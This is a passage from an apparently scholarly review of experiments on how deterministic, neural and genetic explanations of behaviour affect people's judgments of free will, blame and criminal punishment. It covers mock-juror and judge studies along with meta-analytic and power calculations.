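A more direct approach is to ask participants what they think a deterministic story implies. Nahmias and Murray asked whether the agents' beliefs, desires and decisions play any causal role in what they do. Nahmias reports that participants who thought these mental states played no role, a judgment known as bypassing, were likely to deny both free will and responsibility. Murray and Nahmias later used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, to argue that many people deny free will because they take the story to imply bypassing.

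One objection is that the causal order could be reversed. Someone might decide that nobody in Universe A is free, and only then agree that "their decisions have no effect on what they do", because it sounds like another way of saying the same thing. If 45 of 100 participants affirmed bypassing and denied free will, 45 did neither, and 10 gave mixed answers, either judgment could have come first. Mediation analysis alone does not settle this, since the researcher has to assume an order before estimating how much of the effect passes through bypassing.

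Experiments that change the story give better evidence about causal order, because participants read the story before they make any judgment. The psychological version of Erta rules out bypassing by stating that thoughts, desires and plans cause action, and far more students said that Ertans were free after reading this version. This supports the view that beliefs about bypassing affect judgments of free will, but the support is limited because the versions also differ in other ways.

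A cleaner experiment would give everyone the neural version of Erta and tell half of them, in one added sentence, that these brain processes are how Ertans' desires and plans bring about their actions. If people deny Ertans free will because they think the brain processes bypass those desires and plans, the added sentence should make most of them attribute free will again. It should have little effect if people object to complete neural causes as such, as explanatory exclusion predicts.

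### When free will and responsibility come apart

Figdor and Phelan varied the kind of cause and predictability independently. Participants in their first study read that scientists would soon work out exactly how people's decisions are caused. The scientists were either neuroscientists studying chemical and neural processes or psychologists studying thoughts, desires and plans. The story took place on Earth or on a fictional planet called Erta, and the new knowledge either would or would not allow much better predictions, such as whether someone would eat a banana that day.

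Of 229 people recruited online, 147 passed the comprehension checks. They rated five statements about free will and responsibility from 1 to 7. Every statement averaged below the midpoint of 4 when the scientists were neuroscientists and well above it when they were psychologists. Figdor and Phelan suggest that neuroscience may seem to leave no room for a non-material mind. Or people may take any claim from neuroscientists more seriously because they regard them as real scientists and psychologists as something less. The design can't distinguish these explanations, since the type of scientist always changed along with the type of cause.

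In the stories set on Erta, participants read that Ertans, like humans, attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to one another and use them to explain behavior. This makes it less likely that the neural version lowered ratings only because participants had no reason to think that Ertans want anything. Participants could still have assumed bypassing, because the Ertans could be wrong about why they act.

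Moving the neural story from Erta to Earth sharply raised ratings of moral responsibility but had no comparable effect on ratings of free will. On Earth, participants on average leaned slightly toward saying people would be morally responsible (4.25) and slightly against saying they had free will (3.56). This combination is surprising because philosophers usually treat free will as a requirement for moral responsibility.

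Figdor and Phelan gave 128 people the neural story set on Earth, in a version where decisions would stay as hard to predict as they are now. In one group, 60% said people would have free will. In another, 84% said people should be held morally responsible. In a third study, 108 people answered both yes-or-no questions. They were again more likely to affirm responsibility than free will (*p* = 0.036), but the order of the questions accounted for most of the difference. The evidence that the two judgments differ is therefore weaker when the same person makes both, but it is still a reason not to use ratings of free will as a substitute for ratings of blame.

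These figures are also much higher than in Nahmias's study, in which only 18% of students thought that Ertans could be free if neural processes caused all their decisions. Figdor and Phelan's participants were thinking about people on Earth, and they read about a discovery that neuroscientists are convinced they will soon make, rather than one already made. They also read that behavior would remain unpredictable. Any of these differences could have made the neural description less threatening. Since this second study had no psychological version, it can't show how much of the remaining doubt about free will was due to the neural description.

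### Perfect prediction

Unpredictability alone probably doesn't explain the higher figure. Figdor and Phelan expected predictable people to seem less free and less responsible, but their first study found no significant difference overall. Ratings of free will were especially high when psychologists explained decisions but could not predict them, so predictability may matter in combination with other factors.

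In an earlier experiment that Nahmias describes, participants read about a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world to predict, 20 years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time. The prediction comes true. Even so, 76% of participants judged that Jeremy acted of his own free will, and 83% judged him blameworthy. The story doesn't mention Jeremy's brain, and readers can easily assume that he robbed the bank because he wanted the money.

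The neuroscientist Sam Harris used a similar story about brain activity in his book *Free Will*. According to *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, he meant it to expose the feeling of free will as an illusion. Experiments suggest that ordinary readers don't react as he expected. Nahmias and others concluded from them that people are broadly comfortable with perfect neural prediction, but acknowledged that this conclusion would be in doubt if participants had not understood that the predictions were always right. Someone who still believes in free will but assumes the scanner could be wrong hasn't judged a case of perfect prediction. Later experiments found that participants do add assumptions to such stories that undermine the conclusion. The Erta study had the same problem, since a third of those who read the neural version did not accept complete neural causes.

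### Attributing an act to someone's brain

Maoz and colleagues attributed a defendant's aggressive feelings to his brain, but this had far less effect than Nahmias's neural wording. In their first experiment, the wording slightly lowered guilt ratings but had no effect on the jail sentences that participants recommended. The drop in guilt ratings did not replicate. When they combined all three experiments, the data were about seven times more probable if the wording had no effect on guilt than if it had one.

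In the second experiment, Maoz and colleagues collected answers from 6,537 people but kept only 1,897, mainly because their rules excluded anyone who did not feel responsible for the decision or who knew a good deal about law. They later called these rules too strict. But the result was much the same when they included everyone, so the exclusions probably did not hide an effect.

Intuitive dualism predicts that people who think of a person and their brain as separate will be more willing to blame the brain. In the second experiment, Maoz and colleagues asked participants whether a person and their brain are separate entities, and likewise a person and their mind, and the mind and the brain. Only about 9% gave a dualist answer to each question. Accounting for these views did not reveal any effect of the wording. People who separated the mind from the person or from the brain tended to judge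 the defendant more guilty when his intent was unclear, so dualists showed no sign of being readier to excuse him. However, 9% is only about 170 people, spread over six versions of the story.

Neural language had a large effect in the Erta scenario but little effect in the Maoz stories. This may be because readers of the Maoz stories can see what the defendant wanted, whichever wording they get. He has aggressive feelings and struggles against them in both versions, and in the guilty version he also shouts that he is going to kill the victim. In the neural version of Erta, neurons replace thoughts and desires as the stated causes. The contrast fits the bypassing account but doesn't prove it, since the studies also differed in the act, the question and how completely the brain caused the behavior.

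### From stories to real people

These experiments change how an act is described while keeping the act the same. This is almost never possible with real people, because two thieves whose lawyers describe them differently will also have done different things.

But the people in the stories are imaginary and often barely described, and Nichols and Knobe found that the amount of detail greatly affects people's judgments. Although 84% of their participants denied in general that anyone in Universe A could be fully responsible, 72% of another group held one of its inhabitants, Bill, fully responsible for killing his wife and children to be with his secretary. Nichols and Knobe attribute the change to emotion. In support, they found that participants were almost three times as likely to hold a man responsible for stalking and raping a stranger as for cheating on his taxes, though both men lived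 in a deterministic universe.

Figdor and Phelan describe an objection by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who thinks the detail in the stories may matter more than the emotion. There are many ways to cheat on taxes, and college students probably can't picture them very well, while the story about the rapist describes a more specific act. Figdor and Phelan's own stories involved a banana and nothing upsetting, yet ratings of responsibility still rose when the setting changed from Erta to Earth, which emotion can't easily explain.

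Philosophers disagree about which judgments to trust. Nahmias prefers judgments about specific people, because they engage the ordinary ability to recognize what someone wants and can do. Someone who thinks anger distorts judgment will prefer general judgments. But judgments about specific people are more relevant to predicting how people treat one another, because anyone deciding whether to blame a neighbor knows who he is and what he did. The drop in responsibility on Erta is therefore likely to overstate the effect of a neural explanation in an ordinary case.

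Real explanations are also less complete than those in the stories. No neuroscientist can trace every step from a man's genes to the moment he takes a wallet. A newspaper or an expert witness is more likely to mention an unusually active brain region or a raised risk of violence, as in the Maoz stories. Readers then have to decide how much the finding explains, whereas readers of the Erta stories are told.

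Finally, a mechanism that everyone shares gives no reason to excuse one person in particular. Nahmias points out that nothing in the story distinguishes Bill from anyone else in Universe A, so participants may hold him responsible because they see no reason to treat him differently. Experiments by Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) fit this idea. Changing people's general beliefs about free will did not affect their moral judgments, but those judgments depended strongly on how much capacity to choose a particular person seemed to have. Someone who comes to believe that neurons cause every decision may therefore blame a thief as much as before, unless something about the thief's brain suggests that he was less able than other people to avoid stealing.

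## Teaching people that the mind is a machine

Greene and Cohen predicted that learning how the brain produces behavior would make people less punitive toward offenders in general. A story about one driver's brain doesn't test that prediction, so some psychologists have tried to change what participants believe about everyone, then asked them to judge a person without describing that person's brain.

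### Crick's passage and the cheating experiments

The method comes from research on cheating. *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) tested whether people behave worse when they doubt that they have free will. In the first experiment, 30 undergraduates read one of two passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a book by the Nobel Prize winner Francis Crick. In one passage, Crick claimed that free will is an illusion and that most scientists recognize this. The other passage was about consciousness and did not discuss free will.

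The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenter told them that a programming fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read Crick's attack on free will cheated on an average of 14.0 of the 20 sums, compared with 9.7 for the others. Their belief in free will was also weaker, by about 1.2 standard deviations.

In a second experiment, with 122 undergraduates, some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 deterministic statements, such as one calling people biological computers. They then marked their own test, shredded the answer sheet and took a dollar for each correct answer. These students took more than the other four groups (*p* = 0.01), although in a corrected version of the paper the overall test across the five groups gives *p* = 0.068. Because the answer sheets were shredded, Vohs and Schooler knew only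 the total taken in each session, so one or two people in each session may have done all the cheating.

Others have had little success in repeating these results. Zwaan (2013) tried the first experiment online with 152 people and found no effect. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla (2015) found no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5* tested whether the replications had failed because Crick's prose was too difficult and the scale for measuring belief too unreliable. Some of its 621 participants received an easier text and a better scale, but these revisions made no difference. In the combined data, the passage changed belief by 0.06 standard deviations and cheating by 0.08, and both confidence intervals included zero.

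Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five more studies with between 162 and 982 participants each, which were also largely unsuccessful. They concluded that belief in free will is harder to change than earlier work had suggested. If the passages didn't change what people believed, we can't learn from these failures what a change in belief would do.

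### Sentencing a man who will not reoffend

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), including Vohs and Schooler, used the same approach in *Free Will and Punishment* to study how people judge others. They distinguished retributive punishment, which makes offenders suffer because they deserve it, from consequentialist punishment, which aims to prevent further harm. Doubts about free will should weaken only the case for retribution, since locking up a dangerous offender protects other people whether or not he acted freely.

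In a survey of 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will also supported retribution more. Support was 0.24 higher for each standard deviation of belief, or 0.16 higher after controlling for politics, religiosity, education, age and gender. Belief in free will had almost no relation to support for consequentialist punishment (−0.02). A survey can't show which attitude comes first, and people who want offenders to suffer may find it easier to believe that offenders act freely.

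The team then ran an experiment in which 46 students read either Crick's attack on free will or a neutral passage from his book. In what they thought was a separate study, the students imagined being jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first receive a treatment that almost always prevents reoffending, and both lawyers agreed that keeping him in prison afterwards would not deter anyone else, so any extra prison time would be retribution. Students chose from seven options, from no prison (1) to life without parole (7). The average was 2.91 (roughly five years) for those who read the attack on free will and 3.96 (roughly ten years) for those who read the neutral passage. This is a large effect (*d* = 0.82), but with 46 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4.

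Crick tells readers in his passage what to conclude about free will, so students may have deferred to a famous scientist. The next experiment avoided this by using articles that never mentioned free will, morality or responsibility. Some of the 88 students read about brain-imaging research, and the others about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain recommended shorter sentences for the same killer (3.10 compared with 3.83, *p* = 0.04) and blamed him less (5.48 compared with 6.03 on a 7-point scale, *p* = 0.02).

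A mediation analysis suggested that the articles shortened sentences by reducing blame. Adding blame to the model shrank the estimated effect of the articles from 0.72 to 0.45 points. But as with bypassing, the causal order could be reversed, since people who already favored a short sentence may have lowered their blame ratings to match. It is also unclear which idea in the articles mattered. They described research in which people's movements did not match their sense of having intended them. A reader could take this to mean not just that the brain produces behavior, but that conscious intentions make no difference, which is bypassing.

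For the last study, the team surveyed students on the first and last days of two ten-week university courses. In an introductory neuroscience class of 34, the average recommended sentence fell from 3.41 to 2.91 (*p* = 0.04). In a geography class of similar size, it fell from 3.32 to 3.08, which was not significant. The difference between the two declines was also not significant (*p* = 0.64), so the study doesn't show that learning about the brain made students more lenient.

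Neuroscience students who thought they had learned more about the brain also reduced their sentences more (a correlation of −0.45), while geography students showed no such pattern. Grades did not predict the change in either class, so actual learning may not have caused it. Overall, the study provides only weak evidence that teaching neuroscience changes views on punishment.

### Larger tests with no effect on blame

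Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) used larger samples in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*. In their first study, 1,080 people online rewrote either deterministic or neutral statements in their own words. Some then had a chance to steal up to a dollar from another participant. Others judged a participant who had supposedly stolen 80 cents, either rating how much blame he deserved or deciding how much of his pay to take away.

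The deterministic statements had no significant effect on stealing, blame or punishment. The differences were 0.08, 0.06 and 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals exclude effects as large as those Shariff and colleagues found for blame and punishment with their brain articles. This is not a direct replication, however, because people may think differently about a theft of 80 cents than about a killing.

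The statements lowered participants' reported belief in free will, but the size of the drop depended on how belief was measured. Agreement with "I have free will" fell from 83 to 67 on a 100-point scale, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. On a questionnaire with several items about free will, the difference was only 0.21 standard deviations. In a later study with 191 students, agreement with the single statement again fell sharply, but questionnaire scores did not fall. Some participants may have repeated what they had just read without changing their minds much.

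To test whether other kinds of challenge would have more effect than the statements, Monroe and colleagues approached 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island and showed most of them one of six challenges, including Crick's passage, brain scanning, genes and environment, and a supercomputer that predicts the future. None had a significant effect on how much people blamed a character or how wrong they thought his act was. Across all the groups, 92% were certain that he had the capacity for choice, and 60% were certain that he had acted intentionally. But only a few dozen people saw each challenge. Even after the researchers pooled all six groups, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.4 standard deviations.

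### Combining 145 experiments

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler was again a co-author. The table gives the paper's main estimates in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size. A positive number means arguments against free will increased the belief or behavior.

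| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Antisocial behavior and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The arguments clearly weaken belief in free will, but not by much. A text alone reduced it by 0.18 standard deviations, while a text combined with statements reduced it by 0.79. All the experiments that combined the two used a comparison group that read arguments for free will, which makes the gap larger. The effect also seems to fade quickly, since it was 0.38 in experiments that measured belief immediately and 0.21 in those that measured it after another task.

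Antisocial behavior is the only later outcome in the table with a confidence interval that excludes zero. But the reported effects tended to be large in small studies and absent in large ones. This pattern is typical when researchers publish significant results and leave the others unpublished, because a small study can reach significance only if its estimate happens to be large. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the estimates for antisocial behavior, cheating, conformity and punishment all fell to zero. There were too few experiments on the last three to rely on the correction, but the average effect on punishment is not significant even without it.

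The failures can't all be due to passages that didn't change people's belief in free will. The estimated effect on punishment was about the same in the five experiments where belief had clearly changed (−0.13) as in the other four (−0.18). Genschow and colleagues also mention a study in which reading a text against free will changed professional judges' belief in it but not their judgments.

The arguments also reduced belief in dualism by 0.29 standard deviations, at least as much as they reduced belief in free will, and they increased belief in fate. So if an experiment of this kind did find more lenient sentences, it would be hard to tell whether participants were more lenient because they doubted free will, doubted that people have souls, or thought that events were bound to happen.

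### Why a small change in belief is hard to detect in punishment

These experiments depend on two steps. The text has to change a belief, and the belief has to change the sentence. If the text affects sentences only through that belief, the expected effect on punishment is roughly the product of the two:

$$d_{\text{punishment}} \approx d_{\text{belief}} \times b$$

Here *b* is the number of standard deviations by which punishment changes when belief changes by one standard deviation. If the relation in Shariff and colleagues' survey is entirely causal, *b* is 0.24. A typical manipulation changes belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so it should then change punishment by only 0.07.

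Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.07 would take about 3,200 people per group. Detecting the smaller effect of a text alone, which changes belief by 0.18, would take more than 8,000 per group. Monroe and colleagues had about 180 people per group in their punishment task, so they had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07.

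Belief might have a stronger influence than the survey suggests. Genschow and colleagues cite research which found that attempts to change people's behavior changed it about half as much as they changed intentions. If punishment changed half as much as belief in free will, the effect on punishment would be about 0.15, and a study would still need about 750 people per group to detect it.

The null results therefore can't rule out a very small effect on punishment. But the same calculation makes the original large effects difficult to believe. When Shariff and colleagues tested Crick's passage on a separate sample, it changed belief in free will by about 0.35 standard deviations. To account for an effect of 0.82 standard deviations on sentences, each standard deviation of belief would have to change punishment by 2.3 standard deviations, nearly ten times as much as in their survey. The passage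 may have affected sentences in some other way, for instance by suggesting to students which answer the experimenters expected. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. With 46 participants, only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more would have been significant, so if the true effect was small, any significant result would have greatly overstated it.

### A general belief and a particular act

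Most participants in these experiments never came to think of people as machines without free will. Monroe and colleagues' participants still rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 67 out of 100 on average after rewriting 15 deterministic statements. The experiments therefore compare people who firmly believe in free will with people who believe in it slightly less. In the neural version of Erta, by contrast, Nahmias counted only students who accepted that the neural causes were complete.

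Even a participant who accepted the general claim would have no reason to single out the killer for leniency, since the claim applies equally to everyone. Nor should the claim lead to explaining away, because it gives no evidence of a rival cause in his case. It could lead to exclusion or bypassing, however, since someone who thinks that neurons alone cause behavior should doubt that anyone's intentions do, including the killer's. The lack of a clear effect on blame suggests that people rarely draw this conclusion, though the evidence is weak because so few participants were convinced of the general claim.

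Information about a particular act can have a much larger effect. In the study with 191 students, Monroe and colleagues showed a video in which a woman took ten dollars from her partner. Some students learned that she had decided how much to steal, and others learned that a die roll had determined the amount. Students blamed her about 1.2 standard deviations more if she had chosen the amount herself, whereas reading deterministic statements beforehand made no significant difference.

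But the die replaces her decision, while a neural explanation may only describe how she made it. In another study, 282 people read about an assault by a man whose free will was impaired to some degree or not at all. The more impaired he was, the less they blamed him, largely because they thought he had less capacity to choose. A defense lawyer who presents a brain scan or a genetic test is usually trying to show that the defendant was impaired in this way.

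## Genetic and brain evidence in mock trials and real cases

Legal scholars call evidence of impairment a double-edged sword because it can shorten a defendant's sentence by lowering blame or lengthen it by making him seem more dangerous. For example, if brain damage made it harder for a man to control his temper, he may deserve less blame for an assault. But he will still have the damage when he leaves prison, so a judge may expect him to attack someone else.

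If a sentence reflects both concerns, new evidence changes its length by roughly

$$\Delta S \approx w_B\,\Delta B + w_D\,\Delta D$$

Here Δ*B* and Δ*D* are the changes in blame and expected danger, and *w*<sub>B</sub> and *w*<sub>D</sub> are the years that each point of blame or danger adds. Suppose a judge adds six months for each point of blame and three months for each point of danger. Evidence that lowers blame by one point and raises danger by two would leave the sentence unchanged, even though it changed how the judge sees the defendant. In a study that records only the sentence, this result would look the same as if the judge had ignored the evidence.

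### Judges and a man with psychopathy

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 US state trial judges to sentence a fictional man for aggravated battery, in a case based on a real one. All the judges read that he had psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Half also read expert testimony that his psychopathy had a biological cause. The testimony linked the disorder to low activity of MAOA, an enzyme that breaks down some of the brain's chemical messengers.

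The average sentence was 13.93 years without the biological testimony and 12.83 years with it, or about 8% shorter. The testimony also made judges less inclined to treat psychopathy as a reason for a longer sentence. When they explained their decisions, 47.8% of the judges who had read the testimony listed at least one mitigating factor, compared with 29.7% of those who had not. Most judges in both groups (86.7% overall) listed aggravating factors. Some described weighing the two kinds of factor. One wrote, "In my mind, these factors balance out", according to the British Psychological Society.

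According to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*, judges tended to see the man as dangerous whether or not they had read about the biology. This may be why the mitigating effect was larger. If the diagnosis alone had already convinced them that he was dangerous, learning the biological cause could add little to their concern.

The shorter sentences are not clear evidence that the judges saw less agency in the crime, because the two groups gave similar ratings of the man's moral and legal responsibility. The ratings may have been too coarse to show a small change. Or the testimony may have persuaded some judges that psychopathy is an illness and not just a label for a cruel person. That could make a shorter sentence seem fair without changing their view of what the man chose to do.

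Fuss, Dressing and Briken (2015) repeated the experiment with German judges in *Neurogenetic evidence in the courtroom*. This time the biological evidence lowered ratings of legal responsibility but did not affect the prison sentence or ratings of moral responsibility and free will. It also made judges more likely to order involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital. German courts can indefinitely commit a dangerous offender with reduced responsibility, so judges can respond to lower blame and continuing danger separately.

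### Jurors who hear about a gene

In *Impact of Behavioral Genetic Evidence on the Adjudication of Criminal Behavior*, Appelbaum and Scurich (2014) had 250 members of the public read about a man who killed another man in a quarrel over a girlfriend. The defense said he had acted impulsively, and in some versions it blamed childhood abuse, a gene that alters brain function, or both.

Participants first chose which crime the man should be convicted of. The options ranged from second-degree manslaughter, which requires only recklessness, to first-degree murder, which requires an intent to kill in an especially cruel way, so the choice roughly measures how much intention people attributed to him. The explanations did not significantly affect it. Participants then learned that a court had convicted him of second-degree murder, and chose a sentence range. The most common choice was 12 to 17 years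 when the man was described as simply impulsive or as having the gene, and 20 to 25 years in the two versions that mentioned abuse.

People who read about the gene agreed more strongly that they would fear having the defendant "walking the streets" than people who read only that he was impulsive. People who were more afraid also tended to choose longer sentences, yet reading about the gene did not lengthen sentences overall. It may also have lowered blame slightly, canceling out the effect of the added fear, or the study may have been too small to detect that effect. The analysis included only the 191 people who could recall the defense's explanation, about 48 per version. Comparing two groups of that size gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or more.

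Scurich and Appelbaum (2015), in *The blunt-edged sword*, extended this work to milder misbehavior, including acts that were not crimes. The genetic explanation neither reduced nor increased the punishment that people recommended, even though people might resist a genetic excuse less for a minor offense than for an act as terrible as murder. In Popular Science's *Your DNA probably didn’t make you do it*, Scurich said of their studies that genetic evidence "doesn't seem to have any effect one way or another". *Biological Evidence Regarding Psychopathy Does Not Affect Mock Jury Sentencing* reports a similar result among roughly 800 community members who read about a defendant with psychopathic traits.

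*The Double-Edged Sword of Genetic Accounts of Criminality* (Cheung and Heine, 2015) provides the best evidence that a genetic explanation can lower attributions of intention without changing punishment. It compared genetic with environmental explanations of a man's tendency to respond violently to provocation. People who read the genetic explanation thought he had less conscious control and was less likely to have intended to kill. They also attributed the crime more to causes within him and thought him more likely to reoffend. Lower ratings of control went with shorter sentences, while higher ratings of internal causes and reoffending went with longer ones. The average sentence did not differ between the two explanations in the first two studies, but it was shorter with the genetic explanation in the third, which measured sentences more finely. The opposing effects may have cancelled out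 in the first two studies, but this is an inference from correlations, since the researchers did not vary control and danger separately.

*How information about perpetrators' nature and nurture influences assessments of their character* (2019) reports a similar split. Participants read about a child accidentally switched at birth, which let the researchers vary the biological parents and the upbringing independently. Bad genes or a bad upbringing changed how people judged the child's intentions, free will and character, but not how much punishment they thought the child deserved.

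Researchers disagree about whether environmental explanations mitigate more than genetic ones. In *I was Born this Way*, Robbins and Litton predicted that environmental explanations would mitigate more, because people blame an offender less if they see him as a victim, and someone who suffered abuse is more obviously a victim than someone who inherited a gene. In their experiments, environmental explanations lowered blame and a genetic one did not. But in the homicide study by Appelbaum and Scurich, evidence of abuse led to longer sentences. Jurors may accept that abuse is a misfortune but still resent its use as an excuse for killing someone.

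### Prison and compulsory treatment

In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) let participants express both concerns by choosing a prison term and a period of involuntary hospital treatment after it, each up to four years. The 330 participants imagined being the judge of a man who had sexually assaulted his neighbor. One group read that neurologists had found a large tumor in the part of his brain that controls impulses, another that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and a third that experts had found nothing wrong with him. The first two groups also learned whether surgery or therapy had worked.

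| Defendant | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy worked | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Tumor, surgeons removed it | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| Tumor, surgeons could not remove it | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

The tumor shortened the average prison term by 0.7 years compared with the psychological diagnosis, and lengthened the hospital stay by about a third of a year. The evidence is strong for the shorter prison term (*p* < 0.001) but weak for the longer hospital stay (*p* = 0.045). A man with an inoperable tumor would spend about half as long in prison as a healthy man, but about ten months longer in prison and hospital combined. He would be confined longer mainly because the doctors couldn't cure him, since the man whose therapy had failed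 would be confined for no less time.

The danger ratings don't support Allen and colleagues' expectation that the longer hospital stays would come from a greater fear of the defendant. On a 7-point scale, people rated the man with an inoperable tumor about as dangerous (6.21) as the man whose therapy had failed (6.13). When treatment had worked, they rated the man who had had a tumor as less dangerous than the other man (4.33 compared with 5.09). The researchers suggest that people may have felt obliged to care for someone with a brain disease, even if treatment was unlikely to help.

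In the same study, a combined score for blame, responsibility and free will was 0.63 points lower with the tumor than with the psychological diagnosis. Each point on that score was associated with about half a year more in prison, and each point of expected danger with only 0.28 years more. To offset this drop and leave the prison term unchanged, the tumor would have had to raise expected danger by about 1.2 points. These estimates are correlational and would probably differ for other crimes.

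The tumor made people think the man had less free will, was less able to stop himself, and had acted less in character. However, the tumor was a different condition, not just a different description of the same one. It is an abnormal growth that could plausibly have changed what the man did, so it is closer to the muscle spasm at the auction than to ordinary activity in the motor cortex. It is also stronger evidence that something was wrong with him. Participants considered the neurologists' findings more important to their decision than the psychologists'.

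### Blame for a temper and blame for an attack

*Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* (Blakey and Kremsmayer, 2018) came closer to changing only the description. Its 759 participants read about a man who attacked his neighbor with a hammer after the neighbor's lawnmower threw a stone at his window and he found the neighbor's flirtatious messages on his girlfriend's phone. Some participants read testimony that he normally exercised half as much control over his impulses as the average person. The testimony attributed this either to him or to his frontal lobes, which it described as using half the average amount of oxygen. Other participants read that his self-control was normal.

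Testimony that described the impulsive man's brain, rather than the man himself, lowered people's ratings of how much his poor self-control was his own fault, from 3.23 to 2.50 on a 6-point scale (*d* = 0.60, a medium effect). But it had no significant effect on how much they thought the attack was his fault, whether he could have resisted the impulse, or how long he should spend in prison. His average sentence was 8.41 years when the testimony described him and 8.50 years when it described his brain.

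People apparently distinguish having a bad temper from acting on it, so they can believe that a man did not choose to be impulsive but did choose to pick up the hammer. Across the versions with normal and low self-control, participants who read about the brain were slightly more convinced that he really wanted to attack his neighbor, so they did not conclude that his brain had bypassed his wishes.

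Blakey and Kremsmayer suggest that two inferences may have canceled each other out. A brain-based trait may seem outside a man's control, but it may also seem to belong to his "real self", and people blame others more for acts that express who they really are. They cite research by Nadelhoffer and colleagues in which people blamed an offender more when brain data, rather than psychological or statistical data, showed that he was likely to reoffend. A simpler explanation is that the testimony attributed the man's usual self-control to his brain but did not attribute the attack to it. Readers could also see exactly why the man attacked, as in the stories about Jim, the angry driver.

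Attributing the violence itself to brain chemistry may have more effect. Blakey and Kremsmayer describe an experiment by Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) in which participants read about a brutal murder committed in response to a minor provocation. Participants blamed the killer less and saw the act as less voluntary when the explanation was neurochemical than when it was childhood abuse. Monterosso and colleagues thought the neurochemical explanation made the killing seem "automatic and uncontrollable", which is close to bypassing.

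### Genes as a cause of good acts and bad acts

A genetic excuse also fails if jurors don't believe that the gene caused the crime. *Asymmetrical genetic attributions for prosocial versus antisocial behaviour* (Lebowitz, Tabb and Appelbaum, 2019) reports six studies testing whether people's moral views affect which causes they accept. Participants read about someone who had behaved well or badly and rated how much genes had contributed. They consistently gave genes a smaller role in bad behavior than in good, even when the researchers had told them that genes did or did not cause the behavior.

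The researchers' statistical analysis suggested that people play down genetic causes because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. If so, mock-trial studies may underestimate how much a genetic cause would lower blame among people who accepted it. Appelbaum and Scurich checked whether their participants remembered the defense's explanation, but people can remember a claim without believing it. Belief can matter a lot, as it did for the students who refused to imagine that brain chemistry completely determines what Ertans do.

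The finding might instead arise because many people believe that everyone is good deep down and also think of genes as a person's essence. Someone who holds both beliefs would attribute kindness to genes and cruelty to bad influences, even with no wish to punish anybody. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling some participants that the wrongdoer has already served his sentence, which should weaken the wish to punish him but not the belief about his essence.

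Genetic explanations lower blame for conditions such as addiction, obesity and schizophrenia. In *The 'side effects' of medicalization*, Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013) combined the results of experiments on mental disorders and found that biological explanations reduced blame. People seem less willing to treat a gene as an excuse when someone has hurt another person.

Some of this resistance is reasonable, because a gene is usually weak evidence about why a particular crime happened. *Ethical issues in the use of genetic predictions of aggressive behavior* (2025) traces the interest in MAOA to a Dutch family in which several men had a mutation that disabled the enzyme and were impulsively aggressive. A far more common variant only reduces the enzyme's activity. In a New Zealand study that Appelbaum and Scurich describe, this variant alone had no effect on antisocial behavior. Participants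 who had the variant and had been maltreated as children made up 12% of the sample but had 44% of its convictions for violent crime, nearly six times as many per person as everyone else. Part of that difference is due to the maltreatment, and many maltreated people with the variant have no violent convictions.

Jurors may find brain evidence harder to dismiss than genetic evidence. Appelbaum, Scurich and Raad (2015) found that neuroscientific testimony about impulsivity made participants less likely to choose the death penalty, while genetic testimony did not. The effect of brain evidence may also depend on which side presents it. Allen and colleagues cite a study by Edith Greene and Cahill in which neuroscientific evidence of psychosis reduced death sentences for high-risk defendants, and one by Saks and colleagues in which brain images increased death sentences when the prosecution introduced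 them.

Averages across such different experiments are hard to interpret, since a mitigating effect in one can cancel an aggravating effect in another. Schweitzer and colleagues combined their four experiments and found no effect of neurobiological evidence on guilty verdicts. Researchers later pooled 60 experiments on adding neuroscience to a text and found a small overall effect, which was weaker for jury verdicts than for how satisfying people found an explanation. Neither result estimates the effect on sentencing, where both mitigating and aggravating effects would appear.

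### What court records can show

Lawyers regularly use biological evidence, usually for the defense. In *Neuroscience and Behavioral Genetics in US Criminal Law*, Farahany (2016) examined 1,585 judicial opinions from 2005 to 2012 that discussed such evidence and found that the yearly number almost tripled. Allen and colleagues estimate that it may be used in more than 5% of murder trials. Most of it comes from established methods for showing brain damage, such as structural scans. According to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, genetic tests and functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, have appeared in only a few cases.

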